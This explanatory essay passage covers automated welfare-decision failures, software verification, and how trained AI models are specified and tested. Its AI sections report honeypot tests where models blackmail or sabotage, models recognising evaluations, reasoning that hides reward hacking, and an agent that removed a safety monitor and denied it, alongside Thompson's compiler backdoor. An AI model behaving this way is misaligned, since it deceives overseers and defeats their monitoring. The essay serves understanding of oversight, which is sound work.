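The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015. In February 2017 it settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to be bound by the reforms it had adopted since 2015, as it announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held in Bauserman's class action that claimants could seek damages for a breach of their right to due process under the state constitution, and the state agreed that October to settle for $20 million.

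In another federal suit, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), the Sixth Circuit ruled that two agency supervisors were not liable to the four remaining plaintiffs, who had not immediately lost any benefits and had not shown a breach of clearly established law. The ruling did not cover people like Bauserman, whose money the agency had already taken.

### Australia: a year's income divided by 26

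Australia's Department of Human Services began the Robodebt scheme in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme divided a person's income for the year evenly into fortnights, the periods for which Australia pays benefits. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* explains that the department then based debts on the gap between this average and what people had reported while on benefit.

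Suppose Mia earns 2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13. She claims benefit only while she is out of work, and truthfully reports an income of zero. Under a simplified rule, the benefit is 500 a fortnight, less half of any earnings above 100. Mia is entitled to the full 500 each fortnight and receives all 6,500 she is due.

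Mia's income for the year is 26,000, which averages 1,000 a fortnight. Someone who earned 1,000 every fortnight would lose half of 900, or 450, and receive a benefit of only 50. Over 13 fortnights the benefit would total 650, so the averaging method produces a debt of 5,850, although Mia owes nothing.

Every input to this calculation is accurate, and the arithmetic is right. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but it fails for people with uneven earnings, who are common among benefit claimants. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by the social policy professor Peter Whiteford, gives the example of students, whose academic year doesn't line up with the tax year.

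The fault was in the specification. The law required the department to work out what people had earned in the relevant fortnights, but the scheme used an average instead. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that averaging as the department used it was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, who called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

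Holmes had expected to learn how such an unreliable method became government policy. According to the preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes was startled by how many other ways the robodebt scheme had failed the public. By the time it ended in November 2019, the scheme had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

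Many people, including tribunal members, had noticed the error by then. Whiteford warned about it in 2017 but thought at the time that the department couldn't possibly be doing it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme carried on. A tribunal could cancel the debt in front of it, but the scheme kept using the same method to raise debts against other people.

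### South Africa: every deposit as income

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults who could not support themselves during the pandemic. It now pays 370 rand a month to about 8 million people. People had to apply online, and the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) used two automated checks to test whether their monthly income was above 624 rand.

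One check searched for the applicant in government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. The other counted all the money the applicant's bank reported coming into the account that month, whatever it was for. An applicant who earned 300 rand and borrowed 400 would therefore fail, just as Ana did. If the two checks disagreed, the bank check prevailed. An applicant who appealed could not submit new evidence, such as a note from the lender.

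In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the High Court of South Africa held that both checks were unconstitutional. The parties accepted that the databases were unreliable because the government did not update them regularly. People remained listed long after they had left a job or a course, and SASSA refused their applications without finding out why they were listed. The government argued that applicants should keep their own entries up to date, which the judge called absurd.

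On the bank check, the court held that "income" in the regulations means money received regularly from work, business or investments, not one-off gifts or deposits held for a relative. The National Treasury had defended the check as the most reliable proof of income available, and warned that a narrower definition of income could cost up to 60 billion rand a year. The judge agreed that a grant on this scale needs safeguards against fraud. But SASSA itself had described the bank check as a blunt instrument in its reports, and the judge concluded that the government kept using it to limit the number of recipients and the cost. The government accepted that more than 18.3 million people lacked sufficient means, but had budgeted for only 10.5 million. This violated section 27 of the constitution, which gives people who cannot support themselves a right to social assistance.

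It is harder to know how many people the checks wrongly excluded. When stricter regulations arrived in April 2022, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million within a month, but those regulations also lowered the income limit, so the checks may not explain the whole drop. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the organisations that brought the case cite a 33% error rate for the databases and a 99% rejection rate for appeals. The rejection rate is weak evidence that the original refusals were right, because people weren't allowed to add anything to their case when they appealed.

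The court struck down both checks, ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices, and let people submit new evidence on appeal. The government appealed. *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that at the hearing on 25 August 2026, the government said expanding the grant as ordered would cost up to 139 billion rand a year, and the judges questioned whether online applications shut out people without phones. The Supreme Court of Appeal had not given judgment by 25 November, when *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that the government's plans for a permanent replacement were waiting for the judgment. The Treasury has also been pressing SASSA to extend similar checks to grants for children, disabled people and older people, according to *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), a statement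 by IEJ, one of the organisations suing the government.

### Repairing the machine or changing the rule

Tennessee's computer system did not follow a lawful rule, while Australia's followed an unlawful one exactly. The people affected may not be able to tell which happened, because either way they get a letter with a wrong result, but the remedies are very different.

If the machine has broken its rule, engineers can repair it and rerun the old cases. The heating office whose server missed an update can install the update, find everyone that server refused with an income above 800 and up to 850, and pay them. The office already has the information to do this, and it doesn't have to change the law or revisit its other decisions.

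Repairing the machine would not have helped Mia, because nothing was wrong with it. A minister, a court or the legislature has to withdraw the unlawful rule, and then somebody has to decide the old cases properly. That can be much harder than rerunning the program, because an office that used the wrong rule has often collected the wrong facts. To correct refusals like Ana's, the heating office would have to find out what each deposit was for. The Australian department would have needed people's earnings for particular fortnights, some of them years earlier. Where it couldn't establish those earnings, it had no lawful basis for the debt.

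Proof of procedural regularity would not have helped Mia either. In Robodebt, the rule itself produced unlawful debts, so a record showing that the program had applied it in every case would have listed all of those debts.

MiDAS was closer to Robodebt than to Tennessee's system, because the agency had chosen to treat a failure to respond as fraud. South Africa's system had both kinds of problem. Updating the databases would have stopped SASSA from refusing people over jobs they no longer had, but the check on bank accounts would still have counted loans as income. An agency whose system has several faults may be tempted to fix only the technical one and announce that the system works.

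### Why reading the source code is not enough

Before anyone can choose a remedy, they have to establish what the machine did. An investigator would naturally start with the source code, the text that programmers write. Kroll and colleagues stress that this code is hard to read. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a deeper problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Even a reader who understood the source code perfectly could be wrong about what the running program does.

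Before a computer can run source code, a program called a compiler translates it into machine instructions. Thompson showed how to tamper with this translation. His target was the program that checks passwords when people log in, but the same method would work on the heating allowance program. A dishonest programmer changes the compiler so that it replaces the limit of 800 with 700 whenever it translates the allowance program. The source code still has 800, but the program refuses Ana, whose income is correctly recorded as 780.

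An investigator who read the compiler's source code would find this trick, so the programmer adds another. Compilers are programs, and people generally use an existing version of a compiler to translate the next one. The second trick makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both tricks whenever it translates that code. After translating this doctored version once, the programmer deletes both tricks from the source code. The source code of both the allowance program and the compiler is now clean, but the compiler installed on the machine still contains the tricks and inserts them into every new version of itself. The investigator can read every line of both programs, translate them again from scratch, and still end up with a limit of 700.

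Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from a program they have reason to distrust. He thought such a trick could also be hidden below the compiler, even in the instructions built into the hardware, where it would be harder still to find.

This argument shows only what is possible, and all three governments went wrong without a doctored compiler. Michigan and Australia had written their mistakes into the rules, where anyone with access could have read them. An official who wanted to cheat Ana would also have easier methods, such as altering the installed program directly. But the gap Thompson identified can arise without malice. On the server that missed its update, the approved source code was correct but something else was running.

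Diverse double-compiling, a method David A. Wheeler published in 2005, is a partial way to check a compiler for hidden tricks. The investigator translates the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler from an independent source, then uses the result to translate the same source code again. If the installed compiler has no hidden trick, and translation always gives the same output for the same input, the final product should match it bit for bit. A trick would show up as a difference, unless the second compiler contained the same one.

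The investigator would learn from a match that the installed compiler corresponds to its source code, and could then use that compiler to check the allowance program in the same way. The investigator would still not know whether that was the program the office ran on Ana's claim in March.

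## Written rules and trained behaviour in AI models

The heating office's program contains a line of code that compares a claimant's income with 800. Suppose the office replaces the program with a trained model that reads each claim and bank statement and answers "granted" or "refused". None of the billions of numbers in the model is the income limit. If the model refuses Ana because of the 100 her sister repaid, there is no line of code for an engineer to find that counted the repayment as income. Even if the office could prove it ran this exact model on Ana's claim, nobody could read off the rule the model applied.

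The office could write out its rule, "do not count loan repayments", and give it to the model with each claim. That would probably help, but the model also learned to follow written instructions from examples, and it may not follow them every time.

Companies that build large language models (trained models that produce text and can operate other software) face the same problem on a larger scale. They write a written specification of the behaviour they want, train the model towards it, and test how closely the model follows it. No programmer translates the specification into code, so developers find departures from it mainly by watching what the model does.

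### Two documents of intended behaviour

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec and describes it in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its "formal framework for model behavior". In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also dropped most of the detailed rules on style because, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

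OpenAI's Model Spec includes a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. The same answer can therefore comply in one application and break the rules in another, so a tester has to know who gave which instructions before scoring it.

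Anthropic has written a constitution for its Claude models that states how Claude should act and why. It includes the reasons partly for training, because Anthropic tries to teach Claude the principles behind good conduct as well as the conduct itself.

Both documents are much less precise than "800 or less". In the Model Spec, care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, and two fair-minded testers could easily disagree about whether an answer did so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model or the reader what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. If so, testers can measure compliance in easy cases but have no agreed answer to score against in hard ones.

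But a precise rule can still be wrong. The heating office's analyst defined income as every deposit in the account, which wrongly included the loan repayment. A model that applied the rule according to its purpose might have ignored the repayment. But if it had refused Ana anyway, she would have found it harder to show that it had broken a rule.

### From the document to the model

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains Claude to follow its constitution. The researchers have a language model write many documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that live up to it, then train Claude on them much as they train it on ordinary text. They also train it on example conversations with good responses. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring process rewards the better attempts.

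Each of these steps can introduce errors. The scorer, for instance, may be a trained model with no rule to inspect. When Kutasov and colleagues used one such model to pick good examples for training, they got worse results than with a simpler filter. They believe the scoring model, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognising appropriate behaviour in those situations.

Training can also leave gaps. When Anthropic trained Claude 4 in 2025, nearly all of its safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no software tools. This had been enough for models that mostly chatted, but not for one that could send emails and act on what it read. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on patterns from its original training text, which includes much science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

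One test placed Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario that gave it a chance to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude. Almost any detail of a situation could affect whether a trained model follows its rules, including details that a tester of conventional software would rarely think to check, such as the program's name.

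### What compliance tests measure

OpenAI tested models against an earlier version of the Model Spec using AI-generated prompts, reviewed by experts, that covered routine and complex situations. It also ran a pilot study with more than 1,000 users, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. When OpenAI published the October 2026 version, it acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. That admission is useful, but it doesn't specify which parts the models fail to follow, or how often.

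Anthropic's researchers publish rates for a narrower kind of test, the honeypot, which tempts the model to do something clearly wrong. In one honeypot, the model handles email for an organisation and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the emails that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it, with his superiors' approval, and that he is having an affair. The researchers test whether the model blackmails him. The constitution doesn't directly mention situations like this, so the model has to apply general principles.

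Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved across three honeypots: the blackmail test, one about sabotaging research, and one about framing someone for a crime. They then gave copies of the model different further training. (A token, the unit in which developers count training text, is a word or part of a word.)

| Further training | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
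| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples, with the AI reasoning about its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The 22% rate was measured under temptation, so it is not an estimate of how often Claude misbehaves in ordinary work. An office that used Claude to process claims would need tests built from its own cases to find out how often Claude misapplies the office's rules.

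### Whether principles carry over to new situations

Every example in the 30-million-token training set showed an AI refusing a temptation much like those in the tests, but training on these examples removed less than a third of the misbehaviour. When the examples also included the AI's reasons, training removed most of it. Kutasov and colleagues infer that showing a model the right action is often not enough, and that it helps to teach why the action is right.

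The advice data is better evidence of this because it looks so different from the test. In these conversations, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only advises. The researchers split the constitution into sections and had Claude draft a user's question for each, improve the question and write a response. Claude then rewrote the response to fit the relevant section more closely. When the researchers skipped this rewrite, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. When they skipped improving the question, it rose only to 2%, which was within the margin of error.

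Training an experimental model on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, though a model could in principle learn to recite it without acting on it. In a separate experiment, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

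Training on imitations of the honeypot tests lowered the honeypot score but did not reduce misbehaviour on a broader set of automated tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this kind of training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the honeypot tests, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Such training can mislead testers, because it removes the behaviour they are testing for but leaves much of the underlying problem.

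The advice data, by contrast, also gave the best overall score on the broader tests. But Kutasov and colleagues compared many versions of their data on the honeypots, so part of the winning version's honeypot score may be due to that selection. They worked mostly with small and medium-sized models and do not fully understand why some of the methods succeed. They also found that even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what Claude believed than when asked what it believed itself, which suggests that the training was not fully effective.

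Anthropic has used these methods on every model it has released since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues caution that this does not guarantee safety in all situations. A clean test record puts an upper limit on the error rate only for cases like those tested.

### High accuracy and poor consistency

A single accuracy figure can also hide how a model's errors are distributed. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions formed 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times.

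On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on every one of four tries, or 16 correct answers in all. For the same five models, that chance averaged 85.8%.

The consistency measure is strict. Suppose a model answers each of the four questions in a family six times and gets one answer wrong. Its accuracy is 23 out of 24, or about 96%. Its consistency score is the probability that all the answers are correct when four of the six are drawn at random for each question. For the question with the wrong answer, only 5 of the 15 possible draws contain no error, so the model scores one third for the family.

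This makes modest differences in accuracy much larger. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points behind on consistency, at 63.0% against 92.4%. (Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes refused to answer, which accounted for 4.4 of those points.)

Claude Opus 5.5's errors were concentrated in certain questions. It was right on 91.2% of single tries, so if every answer had carried the same independent risk of error, it would have got 16 in a row right only about 23% of the time (0.912¹⁶). It did much better than that. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it got right on only some tries.

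Consistent and random errors would cause different problems in a benefits office. If the model always misread a certain kind of payslip, everyone with that kind of payslip would suffer, and running the model again would not help. If it misread payslips at random, two people with identical papers could get different decisions, which would violate procedural regularity. The office could reduce the random errors by running the model several times and taking the most common answer, but it would pay for several runs per claim.

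Testers would also have trouble finding a trained model's failures, which can be in places where no one would think to look. If testers know that a program contains an income limit of 800, they know to try an income of exactly 800. Among the 12 most consistent models, when a model failed any question in a family of four, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined.

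These figures are not error rates for everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had already caused at least one model to fail. However, 16 of the 18 models in the final test came out after they had finished collecting questions, so the questions were not selected against those models. Humans are also an imperfect standard, since people working alone answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time, below the best models' accuracy on a single try.

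But models made the most errors on questions about pictures, where people made the fewest. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, and reading text in images was among their weaker skills. A clerk might reasonably but wrongly assume that software that can handle difficult logic can also read a payslip.

In another 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question, such as a well-known riddle, and missed the detail that had changed. An agency whose rule differs slightly from the usual one should test specifically for this error.

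### Models that recognise a test

Kroll and colleagues noted that some conventional programs behave differently depending on the time or on which files are present. An investigator can look for such a condition in the code. A trained model may respond to signs that it is being tested, but no line of code would reveal this.

OpenAI reports that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that detects a test could tailor its answers to the evaluators, and the results would then be a poor guide to its everyday behaviour. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

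A model that considers whether it is being tested may not be sure, and may behave the same way regardless. Honeypots are also odd enough that a capable model could be expected to wonder about them. It is more worrying if models recognise tests much more often than they suspect one in ordinary use. Anthropic found such a gap using a method that translates a model's internal state into English. According to figures on the blog monkfrom.earth, Claude registered that it was under evaluation on 26% of problems in SWE-bench, a standard set of programming tasks, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations.

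A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model follows the rules 99% of the time when it recognises a test and 90% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 96% of the tests, it will break the rules in about 1.4% of them. If it suspects a test in only 1% of real cases, it will break the rules in about 9.9% of those. The office that could leave a system unchecked at an error rate below 2.5% would accept this model on its test results and then lose money on it every day. (The 99% and 90% are invented, and nobody has established how large the difference is for any current model.)

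More tests of the same kind would not fix this, because even a long clean record would show only how the model behaves when tested. Kutasov and colleagues partly guarded against the problem by experimenting on models originally trained before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Those models couldn't have read about the scenario, but they could still have guessed that it was a test. Developers therefore also need evidence from real use, and OpenAI monitors its models during internal use as well as testing them.

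### Why a model's stated reasoning is weak evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is itself an output of the trained model, and nothing guarantees that the answer depends on it in the way the text suggests. A model may write that it ignored the loan repayment because a loan is not income without having followed that rule, so the written reasoning is not a reliable substitute for the missing code.

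A model's final answer sometimes contradicts its written reasoning. Kelly and colleagues examined 132 errors that models, mostly small ones, made while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different answer. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had answered correctly.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced the model. In Anthropic's study, Claude's written reasoning rarely showed that it had noticed it was being tested, according to monkfrom.earth.

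Google has published figures on how training can make such omissions more common. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts to get a high score without doing the task properly. The run was small and not part of any product.

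Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that the model's use of words associated with reward hacking fell by 61% over the course of training, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

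If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, matching that 26% rise, it would have mentioned about 89 of them at the start and about 80 at the end. A supervisor who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would have reported a drop of about 10%, even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

In a similar run at Google without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty probably caused the change. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

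A model's written reasoning is still worth reading. At the start of Google's run, a reader could have caught almost nine in ten of the shortcuts from it. If a model writes that it is about to cheat, supervisors have good evidence that it will, but the absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence that it won't. How much weaker depends on how the model was trained, and outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer's account of that training.

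Supervisors commonly rely on one AI model to monitor another's actions, reasoning or both. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used the AI Security Institute's tests of new models to track the properties that make such monitoring possible. They found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

A model's account of its own actions can also be unreliable. A week before OpenAI published the new Model Spec, with honesty among its five values, the company revealed that an agent it had built took out a safety monitor and later denied it, according to Constantin.

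A stated reason is still useful to Ana. If the model refuses her claim and writes that her income was 880, she can reply that 100 of it was a loan repayment. Her objection is sound whether or not that figure caused the refusal. To find out what did cause it, the office can run the claim again without the 100 and see whether the answer changes. It should run both versions several times, because an inconsistent model might have changed its answer anyway.

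## Proving that the announced rule was applied

When the heating office reruns Ana's claim without the 100, she has to trust that it used the same software both times. Computer scientists have tools that reduce how much she has to trust the office. With some, only an expert with full access to the system can check what was done, while with others anyone with a computer can. The US diversity visa lottery is a useful case for comparing these tools because Kroll and colleagues worked out how its operators could prove the results to entrants.

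### A draw that nobody could check

The lottery was designed to award 50,000 permanent resident visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. As Kroll and colleagues describe it, the State Department grouped entrants into six world regions by country of birth and randomly ordered each group. It then took as many from the top of each list as a formula allowed, and screened them before granting visas.

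In May 2011 the department published the winners for the 2012 programme and then cancelled the results. About 90% of the winners had entered in the first two days of a month-long entry period. Some 22,000 people who had seen that they had won went into a second draw. Kroll and colleagues attribute the failure to programming errors and lax management.

Even a correct draw would have been hard to check. The software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so running it again would have produced different winners. Publishing the entries would have exposed applicants who wanted to keep their applications private. The department could have published record numbers instead of names, but a dishonest official could then have assigned the winning numbers to friends after the draw.

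Some entrants suspected that the US government picked its favourites. Winners could also face reprisals at home from people who took a win as a sign of secret work for the Americans. The lottery therefore needed evidence that would convince people who had not entered it and did not trust the department.

Kroll and colleagues break procedural regularity down into four conditions:

- The same rule produced every decision.
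- The authority fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect.
- The rule and the inputs are enough to reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controlled any random input.

The lottery failed the condition about reproducing decisions, and outsiders had no way to confirm the others.

### Reading, testing and formal proof

An expert who reads the lottery's source code can learn what data it takes in and where it treats people differently, but might still miss a mistake. Heartbleed, a security flaw that threatened most internet users, came from a common programming error in code that anyone could read. It went undetected for two years, even by the best commercial tools for finding that kind of error. Entrants would also have to trust the expert, who would have to trust that the department ran the code it had handed over.

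A tester runs the program and examines the results. One trial run would probably have exposed the bias towards early entrants, if the tester had compared the winners' entry dates with everyone else's. But tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries. A form with thirty yes-or-no questions has more than a billion possible sets of answers, and a correct result for one set doesn't guarantee a correct result for another. Reading the code can reduce the number of tests needed. If the code treats all incomes below 800 alike, one test covers them all. Still, a tester learns only how the program behaved during the test, and an official could later rerun the real draw until a friend won.

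Formal verification replaces trial runs with a mathematical proof about every possible input. The programmer states an invariant, a fact that must hold whatever data the program receives, and proves from the code that it holds. For the lottery, one invariant could be that each entry appears exactly once in the ranking. Another could be that the order of arrival does not affect the ranking, which would have ruled out a bias towards early entrants.

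A machine can check such a proof line by line. In proof-carrying code, the program arrives with its proof attached, and the user checks the proof just before running the program. Researchers have verified the core of an operating system, and Airbus has used formal verification on flight software. Formal verification is expensive, though, and it covers only the invariants that somebody thought to state.

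### Why no checker works for every program

No checker can determine, for every possible program, whether that program obeys a given rule. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour.

No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever pay out money. Suppose one could. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, pays if the result is "never pays", and otherwise doesn't pay. The checker's result for this program would be wrong either way.

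Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks whether it helps to put no time limit on the checker. In the paper's setup, an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper decides which may run. A program must never perform a forbidden action, which Pérez-Acle illustrates as opening a safe. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for programs it may allow and another for programs it must refuse. Every verdict needs a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check.

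A rulebook can certify every program that opens the safe. The certificate is the number of steps the program takes to open it, which the gatekeeper can check by running the program for that many steps. But no rulebook can certify every program that never opens the safe without also certifying one that does. For example, a program could search the even numbers from 4 upwards and open the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program will never open the safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a certificate that it never does would prove the conjecture. For any program, a programmer can write another that opens the safe exactly when the first one stops. A rulebook that certified all the programs that never open the safe, and no others, would therefore solve Turing's halting problem.

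Adding more rules does not help. For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for its own certificate of safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would find the certificate and open the safe, and the certificate would be wrong. The program therefore searches forever and never opens the safe, so it is safe but the rulebook can't certify it. The program is only a little longer than the rulebook's checking code.

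With a time limit, the gatekeeper can answer the question by running each program until its time is up. But any checker that is always right will take about as long as the limit allows on some programs.

These results concern all possible programs, but an agency has to verify only its own. Anyone screening programs can use a checkable list that includes every program they must allow and excludes every program they must refuse, even if it also omits many safe ones. For example, the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. The lottery's programmers could similarly restrict themselves, for example by using only loops that run once for each entry, so that the program is certain to stop.

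Ordinary programs are also easier to check than the theorem might suggest. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and found that 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one among those that could be classified. The hard cases were mostly programs designed to defeat the checker. Such programs are a greater worry for an office that buys software from a supplier it distrusts than for one that writes its own.

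The lottery entrant's question is easier to answer than the gatekeeper's because it is only about what the program did in a finished draw, and a machine can check that. The difficulty is letting strangers run the check without showing them the entries.

### Sealing the rule in advance

A cryptographic commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The department takes a file m, such as the lottery program, adds a random string r, and computes a short code:

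c = Commit(m; r)

It publishes c and keeps m and r secret. To open the commitment later, it reveals m and r, and anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with c.

A commitment must be hiding, meaning that c reveals nothing about m, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly find a different file that opens the same c. The random string keeps the contents hidden. Without it, someone who suspected that a neighbour had entered the lottery could compute the code for the neighbour's details and see whether it matched.

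Suppose the department prints c in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, a year before the draw. When it opens the commitment, any reader can confirm that the program existed on that date and has not changed since. In American elections, officials in many jurisdictions have used updated, uncertified voting software in place of the certified version, according to Kroll and colleagues. A published commitment to the certified version would have given investigators something to compare with the software on the machines.

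But a commitment does not prove that the department used the program it sealed. It could also have sealed nonsense, or it could refuse to open the envelope. A court might then assume the worst, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence, but entrants would still not know what happened.

### Proving a result without revealing the data

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a sales contractor could prove that she paid enough tax without disclosing her prices. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true statement, and a dishonest one must have almost no chance of getting a false statement accepted.

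Kroll and colleagues combine zero-knowledge proofs with three commitments: A to the rule, B to the data in a particular case, and C to the decision. The authority then proves that applying the rule in A to the data in B gives the decision in C. If A is the same for every case, the authority applied the same rule to everyone. Members of the public can check this without seeing the rule, the data or the decision.

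A verifier can check a calculation without seeing or repeating it. The usual approach is to rewrite the calculation as additions and multiplications, which turns a claim about a program into claims about polynomials. The verifier then tests the polynomials at random points. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, the sumcheck protocol, which works as follows on a very small example.

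Take h(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy. The prover claims that the values of h add up to 9 when x and y can each be 0 or 1. (The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the claim is true.)

1. The prover adds up h over the two values of y and sends the result, 5x + 2. The verifier works out its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 2 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 9.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 4. Since 5x + 2 is then 22, the prover must now show that h(4, y) adds up to 22 over the two values of y.
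3. The prover sends h(4, y), which is 14y + 4. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 4 and 18, which do add up to 22.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 3. The prover's formula gives 46, and the verifier confirms that h(4, 3) is 46.

Suppose the prover had falsely claimed a total of 10. To pass the first check, it would have to send a false formula, such as 6x + 2. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so this formula agrees with the true one only at x = 0. If the verifier chooses x at random from an enormous range of numbers, it will almost certainly pick a value where they differ. At x = 4, for example, the prover would have to defend a total of 26 when the true total is 22. The same thing would happen in the next round, so the verifier would almost certainly catch the false claim in the final check.

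The protocol saves no work with two variables, but with thirty it takes only thirty rounds to check a sum of more than a billion values. It does not keep anything secret by itself, so complete systems have the prover commit to the hidden polynomials and mask them with random numbers.

### Random numbers that nobody controls

A lottery official could commit to everything honestly and still cheat by choosing the random numbers. A court convicted an employee of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which runs American lotteries, of installing software on the computer that controlled a draw and using information from that software to buy winning tickets.

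A program can compute all the random numbers it needs from one short random number, called a seed. The same seed always produces the same draw, so the draw can be repeated, but whoever picks the seed can also control who wins.

The department could take the seed from numbered balls drawn in public, or from the random numbers that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes every few minutes. But a cheat can put some of the balls in a freezer and pick out the cold ones. Some people distrust NIST's numbers because it once approved a random number generator in which the National Security Agency had very likely built a back door.

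Kroll and colleagues suggest mixing numbers from several sources, which makes the seed unpredictable as long as one source is honest. But whoever contributes last could see the other numbers and choose their own to get the seed they want, so the department must commit to its number before the others announce theirs.

### Commit, draw, prove, check

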